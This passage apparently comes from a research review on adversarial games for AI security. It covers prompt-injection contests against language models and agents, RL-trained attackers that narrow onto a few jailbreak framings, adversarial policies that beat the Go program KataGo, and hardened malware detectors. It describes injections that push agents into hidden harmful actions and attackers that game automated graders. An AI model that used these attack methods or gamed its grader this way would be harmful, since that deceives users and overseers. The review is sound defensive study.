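The largest of these games is Gandalf, run by the security company Lakera. Players try to get a password out of a language model, and more than a million people have played since May 2023. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the game for a randomised trial with 15,448 players and 279,675 prompts. They randomly assigned each player a language model and a setting, and shuffled the order of three defences: a check for forbidden words, a second language model acting as a guard, and stricter instructions. A final level combined all three.

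Pfister and colleagues score a defence by the share of attackers who never get through, not by the share of attempts that fail. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached the level that combined the defences beat it, depending on the setting, even though all of them had beaten each defence separately.

They then replayed the last prompt from each session against all three defences. All three blocked the same attack only 14.5% of the time, so each caught attacks the others missed. Ending a session after three alarms would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every separate defence, because players usually set off alarms before finding a successful prompt. That rule also shuts out some harmless users, and an attacker who can open a new session may get around it.

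In other contests, teams first build defences and then attack each other's. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) released more than 137,000 conversations from one such contest.

### People against AI agents

An attacker would want something very different from a password or a set phrase from an agent with access to someone's email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest much closer to that situation, which the company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

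The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker could write one part of what the agent read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the message. Players could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and every try counted as an attempt.

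Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini failed in all 37. General ability explained little of the difference, since Gemini and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test.

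Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, so there was no sign that players were running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A few attacks that beat a strong model may therefore be more useful as training data than many that beat a weak one. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models for this purpose, but the contest didn't measure whether training on them helped.

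### Points, risks and the tasks on offer

Players do what earns points. Schulhoff and colleagues expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target in HackAPrompt because it was the default and had weaker defences than ChatGPT, but it received only a tenth of the practice prompts. Most players chose ChatGPT, which doubled their score, or FLAN-T5, which had its own $2,000 prize. The scoring formula also rewarded short prompts, as did the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which paid $200 for the shortest success on each challenge. The HackAPrompt organisers wanted to discourage long prompts because some developers already limit input length, but attackers have no reason to keep their prompts short when the target has no such limit.

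Copying further reduces the variety of attacks. Tensor Trust's leading players soon began reusing the same attacks on weak accounts, so Toyer and colleagues sorted accounts into ranks and restricted the wording of attacks on lower-ranked accounts. New tricks still spread through the game in waves. In the agent contest, a single player used one template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios.

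Dziemian and colleagues tried to spread players' effort evenly across models by hiding the models' names and giving each player a random default model. Most models ended up with 130 to 160 attackers. Players' effort was still limited to the tasks the organisers had set. Players chose the wording of an injection but not its location or goal, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, finds that nearly all of the 27 strategies identified in the contest concern how to write the text. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their guard classifiers, so the contest didn't test them.

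A contestant who fails can try again, while a real attacker may lose an account, alert the victim or go to prison. The tie-break in the 2020 malware contest slightly penalized each submission, and CUJO AI noticed that contestants became slower and more cautious.

Contestants may also know more than real attackers. In the agent contest, they could read the whole conversation before writing an injection, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents to single attacks. That is reasonable given the contestants' access, but the rates average over beginners and failed drafts, and an experienced criminal might do better than the average player.

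Some evidence from real products bears on the objection that game tasks are artificial. Toyer and colleagues tried three adapted Tensor Trust attacks on three public chatbots that had refused a request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Pfister and colleagues accept that password extraction is too narrow to settle how to defend other applications.

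Gray Swan has responded by running new rounds of the agent contest through August 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty that followed, in which people attack agent software that is already in use. The bounty's targets are more realistic, but its players still have permission to attack, so it can't measure how many people the risk of arrest would deter.

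## Why do trained attackers repeat themselves, and what keeps them varied?

Trained attackers, like contest players, reuse whatever is scoring points. Their reward depends on whether an attack works now, so once an attacker finds a reliable attack, it earns the most reward by repeating it. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) calls this mode collapse and describes attackers that come to produce a single high-reward attack with high probability. Because the defender trains on the attacker's output, it sees thousands of examples of a few patterns and hardly any examples of other attacks.

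### How a small advantage grows

Suppose an attacker can frame its requests in two ways. Framing A succeeds 35% of the time and framing B 25%, and at first the attacker uses A for only 10% of its attacks. In a simple model of training, each update changes the share $p(a)$ of framing $a$ according to its success rate $s(a)$:

$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{p_t(a)\,e^{\eta s(a)}}{\sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{\eta s(b)}}$$

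Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If $\eta$ is 2, every update multiplies the ratio of A to B by $e^{2\times 0.1}\approx 1.22$:

| Updates | Share of attacks using A | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 27% |
| 10 | 45% | 30% |
| 15 | 69% | 32% |
| 24 | 93% | 34% |

The attacker gains eight percentage points of success and almost stops using B, although B still works a quarter of the time. With half the step size, the same shift would still happen but would take 48 updates.

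### Two studies of narrowing attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that the trained attacker in their jailbreak game presented almost every harmful request as material for fiction. Tava followed this up in two papers in November 2026. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this loss of variety in three runs with a different defender. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The second, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause, using three new runs and the saved records of the earlier ones. Tava's two papers share their models, success classifier and much of their data, so they don't count as two independent confirmations.

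In both papers, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, called behaviours. The defender answers, and a classifier decides which attacks succeeded. The attacker is rewarded only for successful attacks. In each round, the attacker updates twice, and then the defender trains on up to 64 pairs, each containing a refusal and the harmful answer from a successful attack. The defender also trains on harmless requests so that it keeps answering them.

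To measure variety, Tava used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. After each update the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates, then attack diversity retention (ADR) is

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

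An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. Software also sorted the attacks into seven families, such as role play and hypothetical framing.

The three original runs ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates. The share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. An early check would have missed the repetition, because in two runs variety first rose well above its starting level. Counting families could also have missed it, because one run ended with its successes spread over four families even though the attacks within each request had become much more alike.

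The follow-up compared three versions of the game, or arms. In the co-trained arm both sides learned, in the frozen arm the defender never changed, and in the third arm both sides learned but the attacker's learning rate was half as large. The success rates below are against the untrained defender:

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Smaller attacker updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
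| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

In the co-trained arm, the share of attack pairs using hypothetical framing rose from 0.16 to 0.56 over the first six rounds. ADR, the main measure, was still 0.891 at that point, so the defender's training data had become lopsided before ADR changed much.

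A learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks that resembled an earlier success kept an advantage of about 13 percentage points over the rest, whether or not the defender had just been updated, so the attacker still gained by repeating them. Each defender update lasted only about 12 training steps, and a stronger one might have had more effect.

The records fit the worked example. Late in the co-trained arm, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had mostly stopped using alternatives that worked about half the time. Tava didn't measure whether an update makes a particular successful attack more likely, so that part of the explanation is untested.

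Both studies trained the attacker in a way designed to prevent sudden changes. They limited each update to 512 attacks, raised the learning rate gradually, removed the incentive to change a word's probability by more than 20% in one update, and gave words in long and short attacks equal weight. The attacks still became less varied. Neither study ran the game without these measures, so their effect is unknown.

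After 24 updates, the attacker trained with smaller updates had kept more variety but learned less. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.71 with smaller updates and 0.87 in the co-trained arm. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, but these results don't suggest that smaller updates preserve variety at a given success rate.

The comparison's biggest weakness is that each arm is a single run from one random seed. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. Some of the frozen arm's early narrowing could therefore be chance, although its ADR after 12 updates was also far below the 0.70 to 0.76 of the three original runs. The attacks also grew longer, which explains part of the decline because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusting for length raised the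 final ADRs to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, in the order of the table.

### More successes, worse training data

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a more robust defender. They ran two published prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and the one from *PISmith* (2026), against the same language model on 560 tasks. PISmith's attacker succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. They then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had trained on.

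The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method. But there were only 40 test tasks, so the main gap is 19 failures against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The experiment is good evidence that extra successful attacks don't guarantee a better defender, but only weak evidence that they make it worse.

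### Forgetting, false wins and one-sided games

An attacker that trains only against the newest defender may forget attacks that worked on older ones. A defender can forget too, and then old attacks work again, as they did against the spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game. To detect forgetting, engineers have to play saved attackers against saved defenders, because looking for repeated patterns in the latest attacks won't reveal it. Wallace and colleagues did this when they checked that later attackers could still beat earlier defenders.

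An attacker's success rate can also rise because it is fooling the grader rather than beating the defender. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, sending requests that made an automatic check report a violation when the defender had done nothing its developer would object to. A defender trained on these false wins learns to avoid harmless behaviour. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more of this exploitation when an attacker trained on a single goal and an existing detector supplied the reward.

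The way a grader combines its scores can close some of these loopholes. Bullwinkel and colleagues rate each of the defender's answers from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the attacker's goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and compute

$$\text{attack score}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A harmful, detailed answer on the wrong subject is rated 0, 10 and 10, and scores 0 overall. A plain average would give it two-thirds of full marks, so the attacker could score well by pursuing whichever harmful subject was easiest.

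Training also stalls if one side is much stronger. GRPO, the algorithm in both Tava's and Bullwinkel and colleagues' games, compares the attacks within a group, so a group provides no training signal if all its attacks get the same reward. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 85% of groups of 16 will contain no successes. If the defender lets through 99% of attacks, 85% of groups will contain only successes. In Tava's original runs, the share of groups with differing rewards rose from 39% early in training to 89% at the end.

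The attacker's head start in Bullwinkel and colleagues' game helps prevent this, and a larger attacker also made the defender more robust. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished defender 31.7% of the time when it had trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% of the time when it had trained against a 14-billion-parameter one, though each figure comes from one training run. The researchers stop the game once the attacker's success levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to the attacker's few remaining patterns.

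### Rewards for novelty

Researchers knew about the conflict between success and variety well before these games. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explained that automated attackers often either repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both. They used a language model to produce a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success, and had the attacker make several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, part of its reward was

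$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}(p_t,p_T)$$

where $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier attempt at the same goal, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. An attack that closely resembles even one earlier attempt therefore earns little. In the final version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the reward depended on the attack's style. For jailbreaks, the results were:

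| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.31 |
| Varied goals and novelty reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The attacker produced much more varied attacks, but its success rate fell by 17 percentage points. The success rate had a wide spread of 13 points across the three runs behind the last row.

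The 79% success rate also overstates the attacker's performance, because it counts any answer that a general moderation classifier judged unsafe. Only 3% of attacks passed the test for the attacker's assigned goal. The success reward was the average of the two judgements, so the attacker could earn half of it while ignoring the goal. In a separate experiment with prompt injection, the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The novelty reward didn't reduce success there, but the gain in variety was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Beutel and colleagues didn't train a defender on the attacks, so the experiments can't show whether the added variety was useful.

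Attackers can also earn a novelty reward without changing strategy. The easiest way is to add irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues penalised long attacks. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's attacker earned its diversity reward by changing capitalisation and wording, or by putting unrelated text in front, while using the same strategy.

PIPETTE therefore compares strategies instead of wording. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and a program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. A grader then scores from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, and the attacker earns

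$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{explained})$$

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, and neither does a rewording of a known strategy. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly but keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't profit by cycling back to an earlier strategy.

He and colleagues compared attackers by measuring how well the strategies each had found explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 against one model and 0.35 against another, while PIPETTE reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The measure somewhat favours PIPETTE because its attacker trained on the same kind of score. Attackers that revised their injections after each failure had success rates of 0% to 10% against defenders trained with the full system. PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns, so these low rates may not be due only to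 the variety of the attacks.

Novelty rewards don't always work. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, adding one sometimes increased both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. Without the reward, the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, so success and variety don't always conflict.

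### Randomness, limits on drift and more opponents

A simpler remedy is to reward the attacker for choosing its words less predictably. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, while the average distance between its attacks rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. Most of the change was in surface wording. A bonus 50% larger made the output incoherent. Another method, which adjusts each update to keep entropy steady, did not lower the success rate, but it did not add variety.

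Many systems also penalise the attacker for drifting away from the model it started as. *PISmith* splits the usual penalty into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty falls as the attacker's entropy, $H(\pi)$, rises, so it encourages variety. $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ grows when the attacker writes text that the starting model would be unlikely to produce, so the penalty also holds the attacker close to a model that has not learned effective attacks. PISmith drops the $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ term and keeps an entropy bonus, which helps explain why its attacker succeeds so often. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the attacker still repeats its strategies.

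In the example with two framings, a drift penalty with weight $\beta$ stops the shift toward A once the ratio of A to B has grown by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, framing A settles at 23% of attacks and average success at 27%. With $\beta=0.02$, A reaches 94% of attacks and average success reaches 34%. A penalty strong enough to preserve variety therefore also prevents most of the learning. Real systems rescale the rewards and apply the penalty word by word, so these weights don't carry over directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 and Tava used 0.005, and the attacks narrowed in both games.

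*Stable-GFlowNet* changes the objective so that the attacker learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If that rule applied to the two framings, the attacker would use A 58% of the time and B 42%. It would succeed 31% of the time, compared with 35% if it used only A, so the method lowers the success rate by design.

Adding defenders, as GPT-Red's developers did, needn't involve such a sacrifice, because an attack that beats one defender may fail against another. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against a frozen defender were good mainly at beating that defender and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. This agrees with the results from Tava's frozen arm, but Wallace and colleagues give no figures for it. They also don't report how much the extra defenders increased the attackers' success or variety.

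Stored attacks don't lower the attacker's reward either, if the engineers use them only to train the defender. An archive of past attacks, like the ones Jurečková and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues kept for their malware detectors, can preserve variety that the attacker later loses, and it helps keep the defender from forgetting those attacks. It doesn't lead the attacker to new attacks unless it also affects the reward, as PIPETTE's dictionary does.

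## Do game-trained defences hold against attackers from outside the game?

Hardened defences often resist a different attacker with the same moves, but some fail once an attacker trains against the finished defence. Hardened defences do much worse against attackers with moves the game left out. Hardening also does little to help detectors recognise new malware.

An attacker can be outside the game in three ways:

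- *A new attacker with the same moves.* Someone else's program makes the kinds of changes the game allowed, but chooses them differently.
- *New moves.* The attacker can make changes that the training attacker couldn't.
- *A changed world.* The malware, the harmless software around it or the attackers' goals differ from those in training.

### Why Go is a favourable test

The most thorough tests of new attackers with the same moves as those seen in training come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play and played far better than any human.

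Go should be easier to defend than a computer network. The rules are fixed, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. The game is also zero-sum, and a Go program doesn't have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. If a well-trained program still loses, the cause can't be a move left out of the game or a badly chosen reward.

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network to find how it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. Because the attacker began by playing at random, it trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

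The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked this trick, then trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took less than 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

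This attacker beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not come close to that equilibrium.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

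- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developers had been starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained a ring, most of them written by hand.
- **A nine-round game.** In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** KataGo's usual network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

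The table shows how often attackers beat each defender. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches ahead before each move. The December 2023 version of KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Earlier ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New attacker that doesn't use rings | 512 | 91% |
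| Practice positions, May 2024 | Earlier ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round game | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round game | Freshly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round game | Freshly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the final defender beat every earlier attacker, losing only a few percent of the games. If it had been tested only against those attackers, it would have looked almost safe. But a new attacker that had never played against any of the earlier hardened defenders won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, despite being trained with less than 5% as much computing power.

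The win rate also sets a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. If the players play each colour equally often, each wins half the games at equilibrium. An attacker that wins 81% of games therefore gains 31 percentage points over equilibrium play, and a better attacker might gain more.

The nine rounds of hardening made the weakness harder to exploit. At 4,096 visits the fresh attacker won only 4% of its games, and further training stopped helping it. A second new attacker also failed when the defender searched more. By contrast, the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at high search settings. Extra search was still not a reliable defence, because the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

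The 5% figure could also be misleading. It is a share of all the computing power used to train the defender, including the long training that taught it Go. The ninth-round attacker had used 26% of that total, and the game used about 18 times as much computing power on attackers as on defenders. The hardening therefore probably took less than 2% of the total, and the fresh attacker may have used more computing power than the hardening it overcame.

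Tseng and colleagues also found that a weak attacker can make a defender look stronger than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did fairly badly against the defender it was training to beat. The ninth-round attacker then beat all of those defenders. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had done badly because they got stuck, not because the defenders were especially strong. A developer who stopped the game after one of those rounds would have overestimated the defence.

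### Why the defender didn't learn the general lesson

Nearly all the reliable attacks used a ring of stones. The defender had seen many games decided by a ring, but it failed when the size of the ring or the stones inside it changed. Human players find these variations easy to handle.

KataGo's developer suggested a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the experiments. The comment lists about ten features that vary between ring positions, such as the size of the ring, how solid it is and whether the stones inside can survive. If each had only two possible values, there would be about 1,000 combinations. An attacker that finds one winning combination gains little by searching for others, so the defender trains against only one or two in each round. Ordinary self-play doesn't cover the rest because it rarely produces rings.

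Tava measured the same loss of variety in language-model attackers. The consequence for the defender is easier to see in Go, where it learns to counter the variants it meets but remains vulnerable to the others.

The vision transformer shows that the usual network design wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions where all the copies are weak.

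### Later results from games

These experiments used KataGo networks from 2022 to 2024. The KataGo project announced a new, very strong large model on its site in April 2026, so the win rates don't describe current versions.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a more promising network, which alternates transformer layers with conventional ones. They tested it on positions from 24 games played by Wang and colleagues' ring attacker. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.91% for this network, compared with 70.44% for an ordinary one.

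The mixed network handled old attacks better in this test, but nobody trained an attacker against it, so how it would do against new attacks remains unknown. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original ring attacker at 512 visits, then lost 78% at 65,536 visits after the attacker had trained against it.

New attackers have also beaten trained agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to play by competing with each other. When each agent was frozen and a new attacker was trained against it, the attacker eventually won more than half its games, so none of the agents had reached an equilibrium. Human players also found simple tactics that beat the agents fairly consistently. Training against a learning opponent still helped, since an agent trained without one was easier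 to exploit than almost all the others.

### New attackers in security

Some hardened detectors have resisted unfamiliar attackers better than KataGo did. McFadden and colleagues tested their hardened Android detectors against APG, the greedy attacker, which had an average evasion rate of 16.3%, compared with 9.9% for the learning attacker used in training.

APG evaded six of the seven detectors at rates between 3.7% and 17.2%, but it evaded the seventh, a neural network called HCC, 51.2% of the time, which the average obscures. The attacker used in training evaded HCC only 18.2% of the time. A defender therefore needs to test each detector separately, even against an attacker that uses the same moves as the one in training. APG is also fairly predictable, so a second learning attacker with a different design would be a harder test.

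Paulus and colleagues also ran the same tests on Self-RedTeam as on AdvGame's defender. The table gives attack success rates for the two outside attackers that write readable prompts, and for AdvGame's own attacker.

| Model | First outside attacker | Second outside attacker | AdvGame's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% |

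AdvGame's defender resisted two outside attackers about as well as it resisted the attacker from its own game. Self-RedTeam gained much less from its training, so training in a game doesn't guarantee resistance to new attackers. Both of the outside attackers AdvGame faced are also general-purpose programs that nobody redesigned to beat it.

An attacker who tailors the attack to the defence can succeed far more often. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attackers had broken 12 recent language-model defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

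In the simulated networks, a change in the attacker's strategy alone also hurt defenders. When Rice and colleagues changed only how often a scripted attacker used its existing moves, the defenders' average losses rose about sixfold.

Other published tests can't show whether a defence resists new attackers. *Phantomware* criticises the evaluation of EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on adversarial examples, because the researchers generated its test files with the same attacks as its training files. *Phantomware*'s own detector faced a somewhat harder test, with files designed to fool an unhardened detector. But the attacker couldn't work against the hardened detector, the step that changed the result in Go.

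### When the attacker gets new moves

New moves can get past a detector through gaps that training could not have closed, while an attacker limited to the moves used in training has to find a gap left by chance. That is why McFadden and colleagues' detectors hardened with half of the available moves mostly failed against an attacker that had all of them.

The detectors could learn to resist the extra moves. When McFadden and colleagues used the full set of moves in training, the same kind of attacker, also using the full set, succeeded only 9.9% of the time. But training on only half of the moves didn't prepare the detectors for the rest.

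Better training within the original half gave little protection either. The table compares detectors hardened against the learning attacker with detectors hardened against APG, both tested against the learning attacker.

| Moves available in the test | Hardened against the learning attacker | Hardened against APG |
|---|---|---|
| Same half as in training | 8.7% | 49.5% |
| Full set | 91.3% | 96.1% |

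Training against the stronger attacker lowered the evasion rate by about 41 percentage points when the moves stayed the same, but by only about five points with the full set of moves.

A detector can fail even against a stronger version of a familiar attack. Li and colleagues tried two strengths of their pixel attack on the detector that reads Windows programs as images. The weaker attack could change each pixel by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the stronger one by up to 8.

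After the most robust kind of detector was trained against the smaller attack, that attack succeeded about 2% to 5% of the time. The larger attack still beat the detector 70% of the time at a 2% false-positive rate. Training on the larger attack cut its success rate to 9% and generally protected the detector against the smaller attack too. A defender who can estimate the strongest version of an attack should therefore train on that version.

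These pixel changes don't correspond to working programs, so the figures don't measure an antivirus company's actual risk. But they are consistent with the earlier cross-tests, in which training against either pixel changes or MalGuise's edited programs gave no reliable protection against the other. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector can only be called robust against a particular attack.

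Protection sometimes carries over, as it did from Lucas and colleagues' broken programs and in Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet tests. Self-RedTeam trained on readable attacks, but in Paulus and colleagues' tests it also cut the success rate from 61.6% to 23.4% for an attack that often produces unreadable text.

Similarity between the training and test attacks helps explain the malware and botnet results after the fact. It is less useful for prediction, because a defender usually can't compare the attacks in the game with ones that nobody has invented yet.

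### When the malware changes

An attacker may not need to disguise known malware if new malware gets through unaltered. In Li and colleagues' collection of Windows malware from 2024, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before. Joyce and colleagues got good results on 75 unfamiliar families, so new families aren't always hard to catch. But a detector's resistance to altered versions of old malware is little indication of whether it will catch new families.

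*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested this directly on detectors of malicious network traffic. The researchers originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new attacks. They also removed some real attack families from the training data to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones.

For the same detectors at the same alarm threshold, results on altered attacks overstated the detection of unseen attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points. With a gap in that range, a detector that caught 95% of altered attacks would catch between 23% and 71% of an unseen family. The altered attacks were useful only for ranking detectors roughly.

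The likely reason is that a slightly altered attack produces numbers close to those of the original, whereas a new attack family may look quite different. The study used one public dataset, based on traffic from 2017, so the gap may be larger or smaller on other networks.

McFadden and colleagues tested hardened Android detectors on three years of new apps. They combined hardening with active learning, in which experts label selected new files (400 a month in this study) and the detector retrains on them. F1 rises as a detector catches more malware and raises fewer false alarms. The evasion rates are for a white-box attacker.

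| Treatment | Average F1 over three years | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening at the start, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening at the start and with every update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Hardening at the start almost eliminated evasion but raised F1 by less than three points. The evasion test includes only malware that every detector caught before anyone altered it, so a detector can have a near-zero evasion rate and still do badly on new malware.

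Active learning had the opposite effect. It improved F1 considerably but hardly reduced evasion. It also weakened the earlier hardening, because the detector adapted to new files that included no adversarial examples. Adding one round of hardening to each update reversed most of this weakening.

The low evasion rates are for attackers that stayed fixed for the whole three years, while the detectors in three of the five rows kept changing. The test shows that an old attacker doesn't regain its advantage as software changes, but not how the detectors would do against an attacker who also updates every month. The 9.9% in McFadden and colleagues' earlier test, where the attacker could train against the hardened detector, is probably a better guide to that.

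Unhardened detectors also become easier to evade as they age. McFadden and colleagues' black-box attacker evaded detection 70.0% of the time with malware from the same year as the detector's training data. The rate rose to 78.7% with malware from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. As a detector gets worse at recognising ordinary malware, it also seems to miss altered malware more often.

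Changes in attackers' goals, such as a switch from evasion to corrupting the training data, have received less testing than changes in malware.

### Would a larger game do better?

Supporters of attacker-defender games can argue that the experiments were too small to show what the method can do. The nine rounds in Go produced a short series of attackers, most of which used variants of one trick. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it. If researchers could generate varied attacks with much less compute, a defender might see enough of them to generalise. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster attack methods, populations of strategies as in double oracle, and defences that keep updating while under attack.

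Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that earlier training collections for language models were small, so models could learn the particular attacks in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red was meant to overcome this problem with more computing power, a wide range of tasks and many different defenders.

A language model may also have a better chance than KataGo of learning a general rule. Nobody explained to KataGo that rings matter, so it had to learn this from the results of games. OpenAI trains its language models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source, so that text in a web page or email can't override the user's or developer's instructions. A model that consistently applied this rule could ignore a malicious instruction however the attacker worded it.

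A defence can be useful even if attackers can still beat it. Hardening made KataGo's weakness harder to exploit, and a security defender also benefits if attacks take longer or fail more often. Wallace and colleagues note that they tested GPT-5.6 without the other protections around the model, so the attack success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve.

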